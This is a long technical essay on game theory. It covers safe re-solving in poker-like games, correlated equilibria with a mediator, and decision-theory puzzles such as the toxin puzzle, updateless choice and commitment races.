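With the forecast for Coin Toss, this guesses heads 3/4 of the time and tails 1/4, because the forecast makes heads more likely and the opt-out test requires at least 1/4 on tails. If player 1 follows the forecast, player 2 wins 0.125 a game, three quarters of the improvement unsafe solving would have brought him. If she plays her best reply, he loses 0.5, no more than with the rough plan. Guessing heads and tails equally often would be safer and would also beat the max-margin plan, but he would gain less if the forecast were right.

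Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on Leduc hold'em, a bidding game called Goofspiel and a version of liar's dice. They started from 25 partly trained plans and 20 random ones in each game. The refinement sometimes cut exploitability by more than half compared with ordinary safe solving. Unsafe solving did well when the starting plan was poor but did worse as the plan improved. Re-solving with trembles based on the forecast did about as well as unsafe solving but kept the safety guarantee. In Leduc hold'em it also beat max-margin, which researchers had long considered the better method.

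Their work also shows that requiring safety can keep a player from improving a bad plan. Suppose the second player in rock-paper-scissors starts with the plan "always rock". The opt-out payments are then 0 for an opponent who has chosen rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. To keep scissors from earning more than −1, he must always play rock. Re-solving with an opt-out and max-margin therefore both return the original plan, which always loses to paper. With the equilibrium payments of 0 instead, he would have to play all three moves equally often.

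### Learning during play

The methods so far list every position in the subgame, which is impossible in a game such as Stratego, where players hide the identity of many pieces. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) instead keep training a neural network during play. A second network generates hidden positions consistent with what the player has seen, and a small temporary network learns whether the opponent would enter the subgame or opt out.

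They also study limiting the damage from revision by penalising the network for moving away from its original plan. If the player applies this method to the whole game, the revised plan's exploitability is at most that of the original plan plus a term that shrinks as the penalty grows or the original plan improves. An unexploitable plan would therefore stay unexploitable. If he revises only part of the game under a fixed forecast, his exploitability can exceed this bound, though a good original plan usually leaves little room for change.

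In small games, extra training during play improved weak plans. It slightly worsened the strongest plans in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, perhaps because noise in the training outweighed the little improvement still possible. In the board game Battleship, players that revised their plans during play won over 80 per cent of games against players that spent the same extra time continuing their original training. Unsafe solving often did better than the opt-out method in these larger games, but this result covers only play against one kind of opponent, which was not trying to exploit it.

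### More than two players

The two-player guarantee depends on zero-sum payoffs, because a player can then protect himself by making sure that his opponent gains nothing. With three players, a change by one can shift payoff between the other two. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give an example in which player 1 changes his move and his own payoff stays at 0, while player 2 loses 1 and player 3 gains 1. Player 2 could get back to 0 by changing her move too, so the three plans no longer form an equilibrium. Checking the most player 2 can get does not reveal the problem, because that is still 0, but checking player 3's payoff does.

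The opt-out game also needs changing. What an opponent should believe depends on how the other opponents have played, and no single set of starting probabilities is right for all of them. With three players, the standard version can indicate a problem even when the player has not changed his plan.

Li and Huang measure harm by the largest amount that any player could gain by changing only his or her own plan. They prove that re-solving raises this amount by no more than the sum of four quantities:

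- what the revising player could have gained in the subgame against the others' old plans
- how far the new plan falls short of that gain
- how much the opponents could gain in the subgame beyond what the old plan gave them
- how much the players' total payoff can change, which is zero in poker if the house takes no share

A program can calculate this bound after re-solving and keep its old plan if the bound is too high. Li and Huang tried this on two small three-player poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. They counted a revision as harmful if it raised the largest gain by more than 0.02 of the opening stake.

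| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful revisions, best reply to the old plans | 80% | 12% |
| Harmful revisions, standard opt-out | 29% | 2% |
| Standard opt-out revisions that the check accepts | 41% | 86% |
| Harmful revisions that the check accepts | 0 | 0 |

In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds, while the re-solving took 170 minutes. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit hold'em, played strongly without any such guarantee.

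Some of these harmful revisions may not have hurt the player who made them. In one of Li and Huang's two-player examples, player 2 can take 1 from player 1 at once or let him choose between a tie and winning 1 from her. Under the old plans, she lets him choose and he picks the tie. If he revises his plan to take the win, his worst case is the same as before, since she could always have taken 1 from him. But she could now gain 2 by changing her plan, up from 1, so the measure counts his revision as harmful. The measure depends on how much players could gain by changing their plans, while exploitability measures how well one player's plan protects him.

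Two-player games that are not zero-sum also need a different test, at least when one player can commit to a plan and the other replies to it. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Ling and Brown extended safe re-solving to this case in 2021 by adding a lower limit on the opponent's payoff to the usual upper limit. In a zero-sum game, lowering the opponent's payoff can only help the player who revises. But when the players' interests partly agree, he may have planned to reward her for choosing a path that suits them both. If she expects him to cut the reward after she chooses that path, she will choose another.

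## Recommendations from a mediator

Hiding information protects a poker player from his opponent. It can also help two players whose interests partly agree, if someone they both trust decides who learns what. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with the game of chicken. Ann and Bob choose at the same time whether to yield or dare. Ann's payoff comes first:

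| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and gets 4.67 on average.

Suppose a mediator draws one of three pairs with equal chance: both yield, only Ann yields, or only Bob yields. He tells each player only that player's own part. If Ann hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare", so she averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by daring. If she hears "dare", she knows Bob heard "yield", so she gets 7 by daring and 6 by yielding. The same holds for Bob, so both obey and each averages 5.

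Play of this kind is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best to follow a private recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. With a coin toss that both players see, they could only randomize between (7, 2) and (2, 7), for an average of 4.5 each. The mediator could raise each player's average from 5 to 5.25 by drawing "both yield" half the time. He can't draw it more often than that, because a player told to yield would then be more than two-thirds sure that the other would yield too, and would dare instead.

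Aumann shows that checking the whole plan in advance is equivalent to checking each recommendation when the player hears it. This is the theorem about best plans, with the recommendation as the observation. A player in a correlated equilibrium can therefore re-optimise after every recommendation and still obey it.

### When Bob sees Ann's move

Now Ann moves first and Bob sees her move before choosing, while the mediator gives the same advice. If the mediator tells Bob to yield and he sees that Ann has yielded, he dares, because daring gives him 7 and yielding gives him 6. Yielding was his best choice on average when he couldn't tell whether Ann had yielded or dared, but now that he can, it is best only if she dared.

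Ann can foresee this. Yielding will bring her 2 and daring will bring her 7, so she dares regardless of what the mediator tells her, and Bob yields. The payoffs are 7 for her and 2 for him, as under backward induction.

The mediator's plan worked only while Ann's first move was hidden from Bob. Once he sees the move, he is right to revise his plan, but being able to revise lowers his payoff by 3 on average. He would give up as much as 3 to be prevented from seeing the move, provided Ann knew he couldn't see it.

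The mediator might instead advise Ann to yield, while planning to advise Bob to dare whatever she does. If Ann believes that Bob will obey, she yields, because daring would bring her 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it rests on an empty threat, because if Ann dared, Bob would get 2 by yielding and 0 by obeying.

### Advice at the moment of decision

The mediator also has to decide when to speak. Suppose Ann and Bob choose simultaneously, as in the earlier version, but Ann first chooses between a sure payoff of 4.9 for each of them and entering the game of chicken. With the mediator's help, entering is worth 5 to each of them.

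If the mediator gives Ann her whole plan at the start, she knows before entering whether he will tell her to yield. If he will, she expects only 4 from entering, so she takes the 4.9 instead. Bob can then infer that she means to dare whenever she enters, so he yields, and she has reason to enter and dare every time. If the mediator waits until she has entered to give his recommendation, she enters because she expects 5 on average. She may regret entering if he tells her to yield, but she can no longer take the 4.9, and she expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring.

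Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, built this timing into a definition. Before the game starts, a device selects a move for every information set, and a player learns each recommendation only on reaching the information set it is for. They illustrate the idea with a student who applies to work for a professor. The student is strong or weak with equal chance, and only he knows which. He sends her a red or a blue envelope, which costs him nothing, and she accepts or refuses him. The student's payoff comes first:

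| | Professor accepts | Professor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

The professor should accept only if she thinks the student is at least 60 per cent likely to be strong. Without a mediator, the colour can't persuade her, because a weak student would send the same colour as a strong one. She therefore always refuses, and the payoffs are 0 and 6.

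With a mediator, the following scheme works:

1. The mediator tosses a coin to choose red or blue as the password.
2. A strong student who asks what to send hears the password. A weak student hears a colour chosen by a separate coin toss.
3. When the professor sees the envelope, the mediator advises her to accept if it has the right colour and to refuse otherwise.

Every strong student and half of the weak ones send the right colour, so a student who sends it is strong with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The professor's expected payoff is then 6.67 from accepting and 6 from refusing, so she accepts. Only weak students send the wrong colour, so she refuses anyone who sends it. A weak student can't improve on his 1/2 chance of sending the right colour, because the colour he heard tells him nothing about the password. The expected payoff is 3.5 for the student and 6.5 for the professor,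 so both gain.

If the mediator gave the student a complete plan at the start, a weak student could find the message meant for a strong one and send it. No scheme that gives all the advice at the start can get anyone accepted. Strong and weak students would know the same things and both want acceptance, so they would be equally likely to get it. When the professor heard "accept", she could then be only 50 per cent sure on average that the student is strong, and she needs to be 60 per cent sure.

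The plan here works only if the student doesn't know all of it, whereas in most of the earlier games the player could settle his whole plan in advance and lose nothing by knowing it.

Advice at each decision is also easier to compute. Von Stengel and Forges proved that in two-player games where nobody forgets anything and chance makes no moves, the number of conditions that define these equilibria grows only polynomially with the size of the game. No such short description exists for advice given all at the start, unless P = NP. In *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether some scheme reaches a given total payoff in games with many players and chance moves. The problem is NP-complete for advice at each decision and PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder, for advice at the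 start. In one game they construct, the best scheme for advice at the start has to draw from an exponentially large set of plans.

### After a player disobeys

A player who ignores one recommendation may still want the next one. In most later work on von Stengel and Forges's equilibrium, a player who disobeys gets no further useful advice. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) report in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* that von Stengel told them he had meant the advice to continue regardless of earlier behaviour.

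They show why this matters with a battle of the sexes game. Ann first privately chooses normal or better seats for both players, at no extra cost. Then Ann and Bob simultaneously choose event X or Y. Ann prefers Y and Bob prefers X. If they go to different events, both get nothing. If they meet and have normal seats, the player who prefers that event gets 2 and the other gets 1. Better seats add 1 to each of these payoffs.

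The mediator advises Ann to take the normal seats, then tosses a coin and sends both players to the same event. Ann averages 1.5. If she takes the better seats and then hears nothing useful, her best guess is to go to Y. Bob is there half the time, and she gets 3 when he is, so she again averages 1.5 and has no reason to disobey. If the mediator keeps advising her after she takes the better seats, she can follow the rest of the advice and average 2.5.

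Cutting off the advice therefore makes a pointless recommendation stable. It also hurts Bob, who would get 2.5 on average if the advice continued but only 1 if Ann always went to Y. Both players would rather cancel the silence, just as they would the second-round punishment in the game with L, M and R. The mediator could cut off the advice without noticing that Ann disobeyed, by giving her a sealed note for each situation in advance and making the one for "after taking the better seats" uninformative.

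Continued advice creates a different problem if a player is assumed to disobey only once. In another game, which Morrill and colleagues take from von Stengel and Forges, a player chooses In or Out, and after In chooses again. Choosing In twice gives a payoff of 1, and anything else gives 0. If the advice is Out both times, changing one choice gains nothing, so a player who always returns to the advice after one departure never finds the better plan. Subgame perfection would rule out this advice because it also requires the second choice to be optimal, and there In gives 1 and Out gives 0.

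Morrill and colleagues conclude that advice can pass either of the two tests and fail the other. They also prove that no equilibrium concept of this kind that is practical to compute covers all the others.

### Advice for situations that should not arise

Von Stengel and Forges's definition requires only that obedience be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the device added. It doesn't restrict the advice at information sets that play never reaches, so it permits the mediator's empty threat in the version of chicken where Bob sees Ann's move.

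Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, close this gap by adding trembles. Obeying must be an equilibrium even when each player has a small chance of departing from the advice, independently at each information set. In their example, player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing a first, but can get at most 1/2 after playing b. The mediator therefore never recommends b, and the older definition allows any advice after it. With trembles, player 1 sometimes plays b by mistake. Player 2 then gets 1 from one reply and 0 from the other, so the mediator must recommend the first. In sequential chicken, the same requirement rules out the advice to dare after Ann has dared.

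Marchesi and Gatti prove that such an equilibrium always exists and that a computer can find one in polynomial time, as it can for the original definition. The mediator has to draw complete plans, which include advice even for situations a player can reach only by ignoring earlier advice.

When players see only part of what has happened, the right advice after a surprise depends on what they believe. In *Multistage Games with Communication*, Myerson (1986) asked which advice a mediator could ever persuade a player to follow. He called an action codominated if no belief could justify it, given what the player has seen and assuming that others will avoid such actions later. He proved that a mediator's plan can remain worth obeying even after events of probability zero if and only if it never uses codominated actions.

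Daring after seeing Ann dare is codominated, because Bob already knows everything relevant to his choice. In Slantchev's second example, refusing the wrapped book is not codominated, because refusing is right if the book is probably the Star Trek manual. A mediator could therefore recommend refusing, and the player could suppose that the mediator knew something she didn't.

Myerson's equilibrium differs slightly from Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, in which beliefs have to come from small trembles. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) extends Myerson's result to sequential equilibrium and gives an example that shows how strange the required beliefs can be. Player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal chance. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 2 learns only whether the two choices matched and decides whether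 to punish player 1. Player 1 gains 1 from a mismatch, loses 1 if player 2 punishes her, and loses 3 by choosing C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, or nothing if player 1 chose C and saw p.

The mediator wants to pick A or B at random, tell player 1 to choose it, choose it himself, and recommend that player 2 punish her if her choice doesn't match his. Player 1 then gains nothing by switching between A and B. But player 2 will punish her only if he is certain that she chose C and saw p.

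If the mediator relies on ordinary reports, player 2 can't be certain. A player 1 who had slipped and chosen C would report whatever made punishment least likely, whether she had seen n or p, so player 2 could be at most half sure of p. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with an extra message, a "free pass", which the mediator sends only by mistake. It promises player 1 that he will ignore her report, so she has no reason to lie. Player 2 can then explain the advice to punish by a chain of three mistakes:

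- The mediator sent a free pass, with probability 1/k.
- Player 1 slipped and chose C, also with probability 1/k.
- She truthfully reported C and p, and the mediator broke his promise, again with probability 1/k.

An ordinary slip to any particular wrong letter has probability 1/k⁴. With k = 100, the chain is about 25 times as likely as such a slip, and the ratio grows with k. In the limit, player 2 is therefore certain that player 1 chose C and saw p.

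The definition allows this because it puts no limit on how much rarer one kind of mistake can be than another. But player 2 has to find three mistakes in a row more plausible than a single mistake by player 1. The theorem shows that some belief would support the advice, which is much weaker than showing that a real player would hold that belief.

The chain also requires a mediator who can make mistakes. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* holds instead that a player who receives an unexpected message must conclude that another player has deviated. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) points out that players draw the same conclusion when the messages come from extra signals built into the game rather than from a mediator. If so, the free pass would explain nothing. Whether Player 2 should follow surprising advice therefore depends partly on whether he thinks the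 mediator is infallible.

### Errors that come together

If trembles are independent, one player's mistake is no evidence that another player made one. Independent trembles are therefore a poor model of mistakes with a common cause, such as a garbled message from the mediator. Suppose the mediator advises Ann and Bob to stay at home, which each prefers whatever the others do. A third player, Carl, learns only whether at least one of them went out. If so, he can bet that both did. He wins 3 if both did and loses 1 if only one did, so he should bet if he thinks the chance that both went out is above one quarter.

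| Source of errors | Chance that both went out, if at least one did | Carl's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each slips independently 1% of the time | 0.5% | Don't bet |
| A garbled message sends both out 1% of the time, and each also slips independently 0.1% of the time | About 83% | Bet |

Subgame perfection rules out neither of Carl's plans, because his information set contains three nodes (only Ann went out, only Bob did, or both did) and no subgame starts there. Kreps and Wilson's beliefs, which come from independent trembles, allow only the plan not to bet.

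Kline, Huang and Man (2026), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, put the errors into the mediator's recommendations instead. The recommended plans must stay best replies when the probabilities of the recommendations change slightly, and the changes can be correlated in any way. Both of Carl's plans meet this requirement. Earlier definitions are stricter, and each rules out the bet. Myerson allowed correlated mistakes but assumed that mistakes by larger groups are much rarer than mistakes by smaller ones, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens required mistakes to be independent.

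In Kline and colleagues' version, all players derive their beliefs from the same disturbed probabilities, so two people who learn the same thing can't draw different conclusions from it. The equilibrium also never includes a plan that is sometimes worse than another and never better, such as the incumbent's plan to fight an entrant. One drawback is that choosing at random between two of these equilibria may not produce a third. The definition also doesn't determine which errors are likely, so Carl still has to know how the advice reaches people.

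Subgame perfection leaves out correlated information as well as correlated errors. In the game where Ann can take 4.9, it requires a Nash equilibrium of chicken after she enters. If the mediator isn't part of the game, entering can therefore give her 2, 4.67 or 7, but not the 5 that his advice would bring. If the analyst adds the mediator to the game, following his advice is subgame perfect. But subgame perfection can't check Ann's choice separately after each message, because she doesn't know what Bob heard and so no subgame begins there.

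### Players without a mediator

Aumann argues that a correlated equilibrium needs no actual mediator. Suppose all players start with the same probabilities for everything that might happen, including each other's choices, and then receive different information. If it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given that information, their choices will follow a correlated equilibrium. The shared starting point is a strong assumption, because it requires people's disagreements to come only from differences in what they have learned.

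Players could also try to replace the mediator by talking, but Ann and Bob can't get 5 each this way. Both hear everything that either says, so after the conversation they choose independently and can do no better than a Nash equilibrium of chicken. Larger groups can send private messages. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators (2023)* proves that, with more than 3k players, conversation can reproduce any sequential equilibrium that a trusted mediator makes possible, even if up to k players deviate together. Guarding against a single deviator therefore takes at least four players. In the proof, players who receive an improper message believe that the sender was improper only with them and that everyone else is still being honest with each other. They see no way to change what the rest will do, so they keep to the plan.

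A mediator may not know what the players want. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, give an algorithm that learns this from the outcomes of repeated play. It also uses payments to steer the players, who are themselves learning, towards the equilibrium the mediator prefers, and the average payment shrinks to zero.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, report that the vast majority of subjects in recent experiments followed a mediator's recommendations, but that it is hard to tell why. A subject may obey because he has worked out that doing so gives him an expected payoff of 4 rather than 3.5, or only because an experimenter suggested it. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared a public and a private device in a game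 of chicken. The two devices gave the same average payoffs in equilibrium, but the rate at which subjects followed recommendations varied significantly between the devices and within each.

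## Punishing a cheater who could predict the response

The mediator's schemes work only if each player knows just part of the plan. A player who wants to deter someone needs her to know his plan before she moves. The economist Robin Hanson described a simple case in an online debate with Wei Dai, who had proposed a theory of choice called updateless decision theory. Player A can cheat player B for some gain. B sees this and can then punish her at some cost to himself. Suppose the payoffs are these:

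| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't cheat | 0 | 0 |
| A cheats, B lets it go | 2 | −2 |
| A cheats, B punishes | −2 | −3 |

Once A has cheated, punishing her lowers B's payoff by another 1 and doesn't recover the 2 he lost, so he does better not to punish. A can work this out, so under backward induction she cheats. B would have liked to commit to punishing before play began, because A would then lose 2 by cheating.

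The incumbent in the chain-store game had the same problem, and could solve it by posting a bond or building a reputation. Suppose B can do neither, because he meets A only once and can't change his payoffs. He can still deter her if she can predict what he would do.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

Suppose A cheats exactly when she predicts that B won't punish, and her prediction is correct with probability q, whatever B is like. If B is a punisher, she cheats him only when she misjudges him, and he then loses 3. His expected payoff is −3(1 − q). If he is not a punisher, she cheats him whenever she judges him correctly, and he expects −2q. Being a punisher is better if

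−3(1 − q) > −2q

which holds when q is above 0.6.

| Accuracy of A's prediction | Punisher expects | Non-punisher expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | −1.9 |

B's plan affects how likely he is to be cheated, so the theorem that a best plan stays best doesn't apply here.

A's rule must also make sense for her. Suppose her predictions are 90 per cent accurate. By Bayes' rule, she should act on them only if between 10 and 90 per cent of people in B's position are punishers. If punishers are rarer than that, she should cheat even someone who looks like a punisher, because her prediction is probably wrong. If they are more common, she should never cheat. In both cases, like Bagwell's follower, she has no use for the signal because it can't change her decision.

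Defenders of sequential rationality can accept this arithmetic and still deny that A could predict B so well. If B taps a baseball bat and talks about what happened to the last person who cheated him, A learns little, because a man with no intention of using the bat would do the same if it deterred cheating. Her prediction is then close to chance, and B does better not to punish. If she has better evidence, such as police reports about earlier cheaters, the game should include those earlier encounters, and punishing may then be sequentially rational because it builds a reputation.

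The rest of the dispute is about what B should do if A really can predict him and cheats him anyway.

### The toxin puzzle

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem with no opponent. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers a person a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect the intention, and the money will arrive hours before it is time to drink, so the person can keep it without drinking the toxin.

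The person would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But he knows that by tomorrow afternoon he will either have the money or not, and that drinking can't change this, so he will have no reason to drink. If he expects to change his mind, he doesn't intend to drink, so he doesn't get paid. The contract also forbids outside help, such as signing away his fortune if he doesn't drink, or hiring a hypnotist.

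Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. He sees them as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so nobody can form one just because having it would be useful. In the puzzle, the person would get a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin but has no reason to drink it. Kavka had made similar points about nuclear deterrence, where the intention is conditional. B's intention is also conditional, since B intends to punish only if A cheats and hopes that she won't.

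The scanner corresponds to A's prediction, and it doesn't have to be perfect either. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a lie detector test of the person's intention, and puts the accuracy of current methods between 70 and 80 per cent. Suppose the test is right 70 per cent of the time and the person would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. Someone who sincerely intends to drink, and does, expects $700,000 − $10,000 = $690,000. Someone who lies about intending to drink expects $300,000.

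### Following through on a plan

One response to the puzzle is that drinking the toxin is rational. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, describes the philosopher David Gauthier's version, which compares whole courses of action. Someone who intends to drink and then drinks gets a million dollars and a day of pain, while someone who neither intends to drink nor drinks gets nothing. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, but nobody can plan to do that, because planning not to drink rules out the intention to drink. So the best available plan includes drinking, and on Gauthier's view it is rational to carry it out if circumstances turn out as expected.

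Edward McClennen reached a similar position, which he called resolute choice. On this view, a person who has adopted the best plan should carry it out even if he would now prefer something else. The case for it rests partly on a problem with choosing afresh at every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. Gauthier and McClennen argue that a way of choosing can't be the rational one if it predictably leads to worse results.

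Levy rejects this conclusion. Intending to drink is rational because it earns a million dollars, but drinking earns nothing, so the reason for the intention doesn't carry over to the act. A promise to himself to drink doesn't change this, because the person made it to serve his own interests, which are now better served by avoiding the pain. Levy thinks that Gauthier has not ruled out "rational irrationality", in which it is rational to make oneself do something irrational.

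Gauthier's comparison gives different results for the toxin and the cheater. A person who drinks the toxin is still better off than if he had never made the plan, because he has the money. But if B has planned to punish and A cheats him anyway, he gets −3 by carrying out the plan, and he would have lost at most 2 if he had never made it. The plan was a good gamble when he adopted it, if q was above 0.6, but the gamble failed. Someone who thinks a plan should be carried out only if it has left him better off can drink the toxin and still let A go. To justify punishing her, one has to judge the plan by what it was worth before she moved.

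### Ignoring what A has done

Updateless decision theory judges it that way. Wei Dai blamed the inconsistency in Hanson's game on B updating on the fact that A has cheated, which means B treats the cheating as something his decision can no longer affect.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* presents the idea as a way to design an AI. The agent is a program that receives inputs and produces outputs, and the world is a larger program that runs it in one or more places. When the agent gets an input, it finds every place where the world runs it on that input and chooses the output that gives the best result overall. If A predicts B by simulating him, one of those places is in A's head. B's response to the input "A has cheated" determines both what he does now and what A expected him to do when she was deciding. He should therefore punish if q is above 0.6.

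Resolute choice and updateless choice both have B punish, but for different reasons. A resolute person needs an earlier plan to stick to, while an updateless person can work out the best earlier plan for the first time after A has cheated. Writers on updateless choice illustrate the difference with a game called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she gives a person $1,000 if she predicts that he would have paid her $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and she asks for the $100. He can no longer gain by paying, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. An updateless person pays even if he had never thought about such a game.

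Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had developed a related theory, defended this approach in the debate with Hanson. He holds that an agent who could rewrite its own way of choosing would remove any inconsistency between its earlier and later choices. He admitted, though, that his own theory had trouble with Hanson's game. The theory lets the agent learn from events, so when A cheats, B learns that he was wrong to think that punishers deter her, and he may then have no motive to punish.

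Perfect prediction creates a further problem. If B is certain that A never misjudges anyone and never cheats a punisher, then a B who punishes should expect never to be cheated. If A cheats him anyway, he has seen a move that his theory ruled out, like the second mover in the centipede game. This problem disappears if q is even slightly below 1, because a punisher then expects A to cheat him occasionally.

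### A cheater who ignores the prediction

Wei Dai saw another problem, which he considered unsolved. A might reason the same way as B and decide to cheat whatever she predicts, expecting B to foresee this and realise that punishing her is pointless. If her decision doesn't depend on his, punishing her only costs him money.

Suppose that a proportion z of the people in A's position always cheat, and the rest cheat only if they predict that B won't punish. Being a punisher is then better if

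(1 − z)(5q − 3) > z

With perfect prediction, this holds as long as z, the share of stubborn cheaters, is below two thirds. The limit falls to three fifths at an accuracy of 0.9 and to one third at 0.7. B can therefore tolerate many stubborn cheaters if the others predict him well.

The larger difficulty is that A's and B's choices now depend on each other, as if they moved at the same time. The game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, A doesn't cheat and B would punish her at least half the time if she did. In the other, A cheats and B never punishes. Backward induction would select the second, but it assumes that B takes A's move as given, which an updateless player does not do. Wei Dai concluded that the theory removed the inconsistency but allowed more possible outcomes, with no way yet to choose between them.

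When both players think like this, each has a reason to commit first. B's best policy is not to punish if A has already settled on cheating regardless, and A's best policy is not to cheat if B has already settled on punishing regardless. Each may then be afraid to think for too long about the other, because a player who discovers that the other has committed might give in. Writers on these theories call this the commitment races problem. If both rush to commit, A cheats and B punishes, and A gets −2 and B gets −3, the worst outcome for each.

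Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to what they learn in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. Critics answered that the earlier self still has to decide which responses to allow. If B plans to punish unless he discovers that A is stubborn, he avoids pointless punishments but gives A a reason to be stubborn. If his plan ignores what he discovers, A can't exploit him, but he will clash with everyone who really is stubborn. The better plan depends on how common he thought stubborn people were before he learned anything, so two agents who started with different opinions may clash even though each followed the theory correctly.

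### Commitments made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may also have failed to think of something important. Suppose that prediction is perfect, but it has never occurred to B that some people cheat even when they know they will be punished. He plans to punish any cheater, and thinks this plan will do him no harm because nobody will ever cheat him. Then A cheats him, and he realises for the first time that such people exist.

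If B updates in the ordinary way, he concludes that A must be a stubborn cheater and lets her go to save 1. If he sticks to his original plan, he punishes her, although he made that plan without knowing an important fact. Under a proposal called open-minded updatelessness, B asks what proportion of stubborn cheaters he should have expected at the start if he had thought of them, and follows the plan that would have been best given that proportion. If the answer is 30 per cent, a plan to punish would have been worth −0.9, compared with −2 for a plan not to punish, so he punishes. If the answer is 80 per cent, a plan to punish would have been worth −2.4, so he lets her go.

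The people who made this proposal did so because they worry that advanced AI systems might bind themselves before they have thought of everything relevant. They admit that other players can exploit an open-minded agent. In the example, a person who is not stubborn, but who knows that B would settle on 80 per cent, can cheat B to make him think of stubborn cheaters, and he will then let her go. They also define a version that refuses to revise its plan whenever revising would allow this, but they prefer the exploitable one because a B who had known about stubborn cheaters from the beginning would have chosen not to punish, and the same person would have cheated him then too.

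A critic objected that the proposal only changes what players race to do. They would compete to bring threats to each other's attention, since an open-minded opponent adjusts his plan to any threat he hadn't thought of. The reply to this objection has some force when the new information is true and relevant. It has less when B has no good way to decide what he should have believed about something he had never imagined, and his opponent chooses when B first hears of it.

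### Choice or commitment

The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in which updateless choice has an extreme consequence. A person must take one of two boxes. He can see a bomb in the left one, and taking the right one costs a small fee. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that he would take the right box. If she had predicted that he would take the left box, she would have kept it empty. The best policy beforehand is to take the left box, since it will then almost certainly be empty and he will save the fee. If he follows this policy after seeing the bomb, he saves the fee but dies.

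Critics take this as a refutation of updateless theories. Some people sympathetic to these theories respond that they are about which commitments a person should want to have made, whereas decision theory is about which choice is best now. The best choice now is obviously the right box, but someone who had bound himself to take the left box would have made a good bet and been extremely unlucky. On this view, B does best in Hanson's game to be a punisher, but once A has cheated, punishing her is a mistake if judged only by what he can still change.

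The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws a similar distinction. He regards it as uncontroversial that a person who can bind his future self should do so whenever it benefits him. But binding turns the future self into an automaton carrying out a plan, so the later act is no longer a decision. A person who has not bound himself should choose whatever is best at the time. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that one's future acts should count as the acts of another agent, because nobody directly controls today what he will do tomorrow. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma would both do better if both cooperated, but this doesn't make it a mistake for either to defect. Likewise, the fact that a different series of choices would have gone better doesn't show that any single choice was wrong.

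His main example has two stages. First, a person takes one or both of two boxes. One is open and empty, and the other contains $100 if a reliable predictor expected him to take only that box. The person then bets on whether the prediction was right.

| Plan | If she predicted one box | If she predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
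| Take both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Someone who chose a whole plan would never bet that the predictor was right, because each plan that includes this bet does worse than another plan in both columns, but someone who chooses step by step will make the bet, because he trusts her. Schwarz thinks he should take one box and make the bet, which brings him $125.

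Being able to commit to a plan would even leave a person worse off here. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take, when the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. If a person can settle the whole plan in advance, the only plan that still looks best once he has adopted it is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. That plan is worth $75 on average, $50 less than he would get without the power to commit, because the predictor treats him differently if he has it. This result depends on Schwarz's preferred theory, which allows a person to settle on the best of the choices that would still look best after he had made them.

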